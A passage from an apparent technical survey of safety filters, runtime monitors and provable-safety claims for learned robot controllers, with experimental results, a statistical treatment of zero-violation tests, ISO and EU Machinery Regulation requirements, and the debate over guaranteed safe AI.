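A filter that solves an optimisation problem may find no solution or find one too late. These failures appear in the logs as missed deadlines, solver error codes or the same command repeated over several steps. The robot needs a fallback that does not depend on the solver, such as finishing its last verified manoeuvre.

A slow solver can cause collisions even if it always finds a solution, because the robot keeps moving while the solver runs. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues measured this effect in *Shield-Loco* (2026) on a simulated four-legged robot crossing cluttered ground. A learned policy takes target positions for the feet as input and sends commands to the legs 50 times a second. About three times a second, a filter simulates the next five footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it tests hundreds of alternative sequences and picks new targets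 close to the original ones.

In one comparison, the researchers increased the number of search rounds from three to six. The table gives the results for the search version that stayed closest to the original footsteps.

| | Three rounds | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 259 ms | 639 ms |
| Plans with a predicted violation | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| Time steps with actual contact | 28.6 | 45.8 |

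The plans improved, but the robot touched more objects because each plan was out of date by the time the robot received it. An engineer who logged only the predictions would have concluded that the robot had become safer.

Even at the better settings, the simulated robot touched an obstacle for about 30 time steps per episode, mostly because the filter controls where the feet land but not how the legs swing between footholds. The filter also assumes that the position and shape of every obstacle are known. On a physical Unitree Go2, planning took about 200 milliseconds for six footsteps and 400 for eight, and the robot completed every run. Shirwatkar and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee, and their evidence for safety is a rate measured in simulation, supported by demonstrations on hardware.

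### Contact with the ground

The abrupt changes in motion that make contact hard to model also cause problems for certificates. According to *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a single smooth certificate often stops being valid when the robot touches something or starts to slide. Limiting position is also not enough, because a small movement into a stiff surface can produce a large force. The paper describes filters that limit the contact force directly, and monitors that limit how much energy the robot can put into its surroundings. If contact causes a failure, the logged violations cluster around the moments of impact.

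In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called Acc-CBF-QP on a robot arm and on a walking humanoid, which makes and breaks contact with every step. At each control step, a quadratic program chooses joint accelerations that satisfy torque limits and barrier conditions for joint position, joint speed and distance between body parts. An observer estimates outside forces and modelling errors by comparing the robot's measured motion with its model.

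The arm was a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 running a policy trained without safety constraints. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm had no violations. In ordinary use, the filter did not measurably change the arm's movements.

The humanoid was a 19-joint Unitree H1. Its walking policy was trained with a safe reinforcement learning method that ends episodes at random when the robot violates a limit. Muraccioli and colleagues ran the policy alone and with each of two versions of the filter, for about a minute per run. One version keeps the motor torques close to the policy's, and the other keeps the resulting accelerations close to those the policy would produce. The table shows violations per second on the physical robot.

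| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque version cut total violations by 92%, but almost all of the drop was in torque-limit violations. Capping the torques would probably have achieved much of this reduction. The remaining violations all involved joint speed. Those fell by about a quarter with one version and rose by about a quarter with the other.

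Muraccioli and colleagues suggest that the observer contributed to these violations. It smooths its estimates to remove noise, so it lags behind the sudden forces that occur when a foot strikes the ground. The robot's official model also had a mass error of more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight, which the researchers could only partly correct. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, neither version of the filter had any violations.

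The theory predicts this kind of result. Suppose the real acceleration of a joint can differ from the planned one by up to δ. If the joint starts within its speed limit, the proof guarantees only that it will not exceed the limit by more than δ/λ, where λ plays the same role as α in the wall example. With δ = 5 rad/s² and λ = 50 per second, the excess could reach 0.1 rad/s. An engineer who knows δ can lower the filter's speed limit by this amount. Increasing λ also reduces the excess but has the same drawback as a large α.

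The proof for Acc-CBF-QP therefore allows small violations when the model is imperfect and does not apply when the quadratic program has no solution. Each calculation took about 0.35 of the available 2.5 milliseconds, so time was not a problem. But on simulated uneven ground, conflicting constraints produced infeasibility rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. The researchers tried two responses, damping the joints and returning to the policy with a cap on its torques. Neither has a formal guarantee, and they found no significant difference in how long the robot kept going.

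The proof also does not cover balance, because staying upright is not one of the limits. In simulated tests with a fast walking command, the filter prevented every violation, but all the runs ended in a fall, typically after about 3 seconds. Without the filter, the runs typically ended after 2.6 seconds with a joint-limit violation or a self-collision.

### When no safe action exists

A strong push can put a humanoid in a state where it cannot avoid hitting someone, so projection has no solution. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that still produces a useful action in such states.

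One neural network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action, even if the robot then behaves as safely as it can. Harm here is how far any part of the robot enters a protected area, such as the space around a person. A second network corrects the policy's action, and its training minimises

|corrected action − proposed action|² + λ × max(0, estimated harm + margin).

If a safe action exists, a large λ pushes the network toward the safe action closest to the policy's. If every action leads to harm, the second term dominates, and the network moves toward the action with the least estimated harm. The robot does not have to detect when no safe action exists or switch to another controller.

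Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated 29-joint Unitree G1 in 4,096 runs per task. When the robot walked near protected areas, it stayed out of them in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.37% without the filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. When it was also pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85.45% of runs, compared with 21.53% without the filter. If the robot could not both stay upright and stay clear, it fell away from the protected area. The researchers did not count falls as unsafe or measure how hard the robot hit the ground.

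Zhang and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical G1, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot recovered its balance, and after a strong one it fell away from the boxes. Its laser scanner updated only 10 times a second, so the filter's data could be a tenth of a second old. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.2 m in that time. The tests produced no safety statistics, and the researchers did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. FAITH's safety condition is a learned estimate, and they state that it has no formal guarantee.

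### Simplified models

An engineer can get a safety proof for a robot with many joints by planning its motion with a simplified model, such as a point that moves at the commanded speed. A lower-level controller then makes the real robot follow the point. If the engineer can prove that the robot never strays more than a distance e from the point, keeping the point at least e away from every obstacle is enough to keep the robot safe.

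It is hard to find a tracking-error bound e that is both small and correct. If the planner's point can stop instantly, it may stop right at the wall, but the real robot needs another metre to stop from 2 m/s, so e has to be at least 1 m. If the planner slows the point by at most 1.5 m/s², the robot's brakes can follow it closely. An e of 0.1 m might then be realistic, and the point would only have to stop 0.1 m before the wall.

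Leaving out the bound can make the filter useless. In a one-dimensional test by Zhang and colleagues, a filter that used a simplified model and ignored the limit on acceleration kept 99.95% of runs safe with a cautious setting but none with a more aggressive one. On the four-legged robot, Shirwatkar and colleagues found that two filters based on simplified models led to more contact with obstacles and changed the footsteps more than their full simulation did.

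### Monitoring the assumptions

An engineer can also have the robot check the proof's assumptions while it is running. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each assumption:

- what the assumption is;
- which signal tests it, and how often;
- what value shows that it no longer holds;
- how the robot must respond, and by when;
- who has the authority to confirm or resolve the problem.

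In the wall example, the assumption could be that the brakes slow the robot at 1.6 m/s² or more. The robot would measure its deceleration at every stop. If the value fell below 1.7 m/s², the robot would stay stopped until a technician had checked the brakes. Setting the threshold above the assumed value leaves time to respond before the proof stops applying.

The deadline for switching controllers has to include the time the switch takes. The monitor in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) predicts when switching to the recovery controller would first fail to bring the robot into a region that this controller can handle. In the wall example with fresh brakes and a 0.1-second switch, the monitor has to act while the robot is still 1.42 m from the wall, rather than 1 m.

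If the filter intervenes more often from week to week, safety margins may be shrinking even though nothing has gone wrong yet. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds only to reduce interventions can hide such a decline. A robot can also have a perfect collision record because it hardly ever moves, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting the collision rate together with how often the robot uses its fallbacks.

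Monitors can fail too. If the filter, the fallback and the monitor all rely on the same distance sensor, one fault can disable all three. *Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately. The monitor's software may also contain errors. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work with people, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The proof covers the same program that runs, so no error can arise from translating a verified model into a separate program. The proof covers the monitor's logic but not the accuracy of its sensor data, and its developers have not yet run it on a physical robot.

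No monitor can protect against a change that is too sudden. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s when it drives onto oil 1 m from the wall, it may detect the weak braking immediately and still be unable to stop in time.

### Limits on where the robot may operate

Engineers can keep the robot away from conditions that the proof does not cover. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in safety-critical robotics, in which the learned policy may act only while monitors confirm that the robot is inside a region where the safety conditions can be enforced. Outside that region, a simpler controller with well-understood behaviour takes over.

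The limits can cover places, speeds, loads and weather. Suppose the robot's sensors reliably detect obstacles 1.5 m ahead. With the 0.1-second delay and brakes of 1.6 m/s², and ignoring measurement error, the robot can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 1.84 m/s. If dust reduces the range to 1 m, the limit falls to about 1.44 m/s. The robot must slow down before it enters the dusty area, because at 1.84 m/s in the dust it may detect an obstacle too late to stop.

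## Comparing assumptions and judging a claim of provable safety

Every method of safe learning relies on assumptions. For example, a robot that slows down before it enters a dusty area relies on assumptions about its brakes, sensors and reaction time. The methods differ in how much an engineer must know before the robot starts to move. The table compares five groups of methods. The example sizes come from published work, and some go beyond what the theorems cover.

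| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Needed at the start | Strength of the guarantee | Covers training? | Size demonstrated | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | None | A cost, a budget, and a robot or simulator to practise on | Limit on the average cost | Only loosely | Simulated humanoid with 102 state variables | Sampling and approximation errors; conditions unlike those in training |
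| Explicit certificate with projection | Equations or an accurate simulator, plus a disturbance bound | A certificate that respects the actuator limits | Every time step, or high probability if the model is learned | Yes | 2 to 5 state variables for computer-checked neural certificates; seven-joint arm with hand-written constraints | Model errors beyond the bound; constraints that no action can satisfy together |
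| Fallback checking | Equations or an accurate simulator, plus a disturbance bound | A fallback controller and a final safe set | Every time step | Yes | Simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables; six-joint arm near a person | A fallback that performs worse than predicted |
| Learned safety critic | None | Usually data that include failures or near-failures | At most a limit on the average cost | The filter can run during training, but without a proof for each step | Simulated humanoid with 29 joints | Usually no proof to void; the filter fails when the critic underestimates a danger |
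| Progressive exploration | A learned model, plus a limit on how irregular the real motion can be | A safe policy or region | High probability of staying in a safe region, or of keeping the average cost within budget | Yes | 2 state variables for the safe region; race car with 45 inputs, outside the theorem | A limit that is too optimistic; a robot that changes |

### Why stronger guarantees cost more

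Zhao and colleagues found that every guarantee in their survey depends on an assumption about the dynamics or on other prior knowledge. When the engineer has the equations or a perfect simulator, a strict proof can be straightforward, but it often covers only one kind of robot. The proof for the ShieldNN filter, for example, applies only to vehicles that move like a simplified bicycle. When the engineer has only recorded data, the guarantee is usually probabilistic. The dynamics of humanoids and snake robots are so complicated that it is hard to prove anything about them.

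A hard guarantee has to hold for every robot that fits what the engineer knows. If the brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s², the robot needs at most 1.25 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the engineer knows only that they deliver at least 0.5 m/s², the robot must allow 4 m. If the engineer cannot name any minimum, no distance is guaranteed to be enough. The engineer can then measure the brakes, accept a small probability that they are worse than assumed, or limit only the average number of collisions.

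A certificate also has to hold at every state, and the work of checking this grows quickly with the number of state variables. MIND, which builds a safety filter around a neural network model, needs exponentially more data as that number grows. It also assumes the network matches the robot exactly.

Fallback checking avoids much of this work, which is how it provides a hard guarantee for a ten-variable quadrotor. But it confines the robot to states from which the fallback can return it to safety.

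An assumption that sounds weak is not always easier to trust than a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues note that even a limit on how fast the dynamics can change is hard to verify in practice.

### Choosing a method

Choosing a method starts with the safety requirement. If the robot is allowed to exceed a limit occasionally, such as one on energy use or wear, constrained learning is usually enough. Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage. They recommend probabilistic methods where there is no firm bound on model and sensor errors.

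For a limit that must hold at every step, the choice depends on what the engineer has:

- **A fallback controller, and equations or a simulator to predict it.** Check the fallback before every action. This usually takes the least preparation.
- **Equations but no fallback.** With up to about five state variables, compute the safe set or verify a barrier function, and project unsafe actions. With more, train a recovery policy and check its simulated manoeuvres, as PS2-RL does.
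- **A simulator but no fallback.** If the robot is simple enough for a known design rule, search for safe actions with simulator queries, as ISSA does. Otherwise, train a recovery policy in the simulator. In both cases, use recordings from the real robot to bound the simulator's error.
- **A safe starting policy but no reliable model.** Explore progressively, provided that someone can justify the assumed limit on how irregular the motion can be. Most of these methods guarantee only the average cost, so they may not meet the requirement.
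- **None of these.** No method can give a hard guarantee yet. The engineer can fence the robot off or fit weaker motors while collecting the data for a model. A learned critic may reduce violations in the meantime, and tests of the frozen policy can bound how often they occur.

The robot driving toward a wall belongs in the first group, because full braking always prevents a collision if it starts early enough. A walking humanoid is much harder to classify, because it may fall over if it stops abruptly.

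One robot can use several methods. Brunke and colleagues observe that engineers often mix levels of safety, for example by treating motor limits as hard constraints and state limits as soft ones. A delivery robot could use a fallback check to avoid people and a cost budget to limit battery wear.

### Questions for judging a claim

Six questions reveal most of the weaknesses in a claim of provable safety:

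1. What is the limit, and does it apply to every step, to a share of runs, or to an average?
2. From which starting states does the guarantee hold, and for how long?
3. What does the proof assume about the robot, its sensors and the people around it, and how did the developers check each assumption?
4. Does the program on the robot match the algorithm in the theorem?
5. Does the guarantee cover training and later updates?
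6. How much useful work can the robot still do?

Suppose a company reports "zero violations in 10,000 test episodes". This is a test result, so there is no theorem to examine. If each episode has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of 10,000 clean episodes in a row is

(1 − p)^10,000.

Suppose a robot completes 10,000 independent test episodes without a safety violation. If the probability of a violation in each episode is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 3 violations per 10,000 episodes. In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the bound is about 3/n.

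A bound of three violations per 10,000 episodes may be too high for a product. If 100 robots each complete 100 episodes a day, the test cannot rule out an average of three violations a day across the fleet. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a violation.

The unit of measurement also matters. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and performs 99% of them as intended still makes 100 mistakes a day.

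The calculation requires independent episodes. If the company used 100 starting positions and ran each one 100 times in a simulator without randomness, it ran only 100 distinct trials, and the bound rises to about 3%. The company must also have chosen the policy before the test. Suppose it tested 20 policies, each with a true violation rate of 5 in 10,000, and reported only the best result. The chance that at least one of them completes 10,000 clean episodes is about 13%, so the company can no longer claim 95% confidence.

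Even a careful test covers only the conditions in which it took place, so ten thousand stops on a dry floor give no bound for stops on a wet one.

Now suppose the company says that "the filter guarantees safety". This does not name a limit or any assumptions, so nobody can check it. For the robot and the wall, a better claim would be:

> From any starting state in the certified set, the robot never hits a wall that its sensors detect in time, as long as its brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s², its commands take effect within 0.1 seconds, and its estimates are within 5 cm of the true distance and 0.1 m/s of the true speed.

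The longer claim guarantees less, but an engineer can test each part of it. It also shows what the filter does not cover, such as a person who walks into the robot from behind.

The company should also explain what evidence supports the model. If it tested the filter in the same simulator that the filter uses for its predictions, a perfect record shows that the program works as intended, but not that the simulator is accurate. The program may also differ from the theorem, as it did when model predictive shielding broke the limits in the PS2-RL experiments.

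Finally, since a robot that hardly ever moves would satisfy the claim, the company should report how well the robot completes its task and how often the filter intervenes.

### From a proof to an approved machine

A proof usually covers one hazard, while official approval concerns the whole machine. ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. The third edition of its first part, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers safe design, risk reduction and the information users need. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because an arm has no definite task until someone installs it with a tool. The second part covers that installation. The first part does not apply to medical robots, consumer products or service robots that the public can approach.

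This edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011. Work on it took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Functional safety concerns whether protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when they are needed. A theorem about a filter usually assumes that the computer and sensors work, so it does not establish functional safety.

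Limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, on the website Humanoid Liability, reports that these limits are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, which refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots". The new wording makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade. A filter can enforce a speed or energy limit based on the contact limits, but the engineer has to derive it for the actual tool and the body parts it could hit.

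#### Robots that balance

Robots that balance actively are already in use, but safety standards do not fully cover them. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled designs. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a home. A second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications.

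Whether cutting the power is a safe fallback depends on the robot. It stops a wheeled cart if its brakes engage automatically, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone. A safety proof for a humanoid therefore needs a fallback that keeps working while the robot lowers itself to the ground.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that safety standards lag behind the technology.

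#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine or putting it into service, manufacturers must show that it meets the regulation's health and safety requirements. The regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which probably include many of the robots in academic experiments.

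The strictest assessment procedures apply to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The manufacturer cannot certify such a system unless an independent assessment body examines the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's quality system. The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, which can make harm more likely or more severe. The rule does not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

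This distinction may favour a fixed filter around a learned policy. If the policy only performs the task and fixed code prevents collisions, the safety function does not use machine learning. The manufacturer may then be able to do its own assessment of the filter, although for some safety components, such as logic units that ensure safety functions, it can do so only if the design follows official standards. A learned safety critic seems to fall clearly under the strict rule. PS2-RL is harder to classify, because fixed code checks each recovery but a neural network carries it out.

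It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that it does, because the unpredictable behaviour develops during training and appears during operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, but the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* also reads the wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general. A manufacturer would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

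The European Union also sets requirements for how control systems behave:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.
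- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The rule about movement space is a state-wise constraint, so a budget for average violations would fit it poorly. The ban on hazardous changes also affects progressive methods, which enlarge the permitted region as they learn. A manufacturer could perhaps comply by fixing an outer boundary in the risk assessment and letting the robot enlarge the region only within it. If someone later makes an unplanned change that creates or increases a hazard, and the machine then needs significant new protection, it must go through a new conformity assessment.

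A manufacturer does not need a mathematical proof to meet any of these requirements. A proof can support the risk assessment by showing that the robot stays within its movement space under stated conditions. The manufacturer must still deal with hardware faults, foreseeable misuse, tampering, electric shock and sharp edges.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The detailed rules should apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect AI Act duties. According to the Department for the Economy (2026) in Northern Ireland, these duties include risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that official AI standards under the regulation are not yet available. Until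 they are, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

### Are proofs about physical systems worth their cost?

Researchers disagree about how much proofs can contribute to the safety of systems that act in the physical world. Much of the debate concerns AI in general, but the arguments apply to robots too.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues for quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the robot and the wall, these are the equations of motion with a disturbance bound, the limit d ≥ 0, and the proof. The world model should cover all the effects that matter to the specification, overestimating them where possible, but it can leave out the rest.

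Provable safety is attractive because society could decide how much risk it accepts and then demand evidence that a system stays below that level. Some supporters add that the work of proving a result is done only once, and that engineers can use one proven result to help prove another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but acknowledges that sound models of physical effects are still hard to build.

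Critics reply that the main risk is an error in the model or the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to make models and measurements accurate enough to support strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a developer who has a proof must still convince others that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong.

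In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that correct behaviour is fundamentally hard to specify, not just hard in practice. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This seems more relevant to an instruction such as "do not upset the patient" than to a distance limit, which is easy to state exactly.

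*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the original proposal's co-authors, calls Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques the most substantive. Dickson had described supporters as expecting proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the aim is a known level of risk.

Engineers can raise the confidence of a guarantee about brakes by collecting more data, as long as the conditions stay the same. In the earlier conformance example, 20 recorded stops were enough to cover a new stop with an average probability of about 95%, and 999 stops would raise this to 99.9%. One counter-argument is that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100%. This is not true of brakes, though it may be true of the possible effects of a very capable AI system.

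A robot's safety guarantee is conditional. The proof shows that the robot is safe if its brakes deliver 1.6 m/s², and a monitor checks during operation whether they still do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that such monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. The objection is weak for robots because their guarantee depends on the condition being monitored, but it is a fair criticism of the term "guaranteed safe", which suggests that no such check is necessary.

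Dividing the risk among the assumptions clarifies the disagreement. If the proof is correct and the program matches it, a collision can happen only when an assumption fails, so the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails. Suppose the brakes are weaker than assumed in 1 of 100,000 runs, and the sensors miss an obstacle in 1 of 10,000. The risk is then at most 1.1 in 10,000 runs, and the sensors account for nearly all of that bound. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof moves the problem to the assumptions, but engineers can then see which part of the system to improve.

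Perception is often the harder part. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a braking calculation is correct but cannot exactly define what a person looks like to a camera. Proofs therefore seem most useful where the engineer controls the surroundings or can use simple sensors, and some critics accept that the approach suits closed, well-understood settings.

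A proof also has an advantage over testing when a robot keeps learning. To bound the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000 episodes, an engineer needs about 30,000 test episodes without a failure for each policy. If training produces 1,000 policies, that is 30 million episodes, and the tests expose people or equipment to unproven policies. A filter with a proof covers all 1,000 policies, as long as its assumptions hold for each of them. Brake strength hardly depends on the policy, so the engineer can measure it separately. The error of a learned model can depend heavily on the policy, as the quadrotor tests with Koopman models showed, and the engineer then has to check it again whenever the policy changes.
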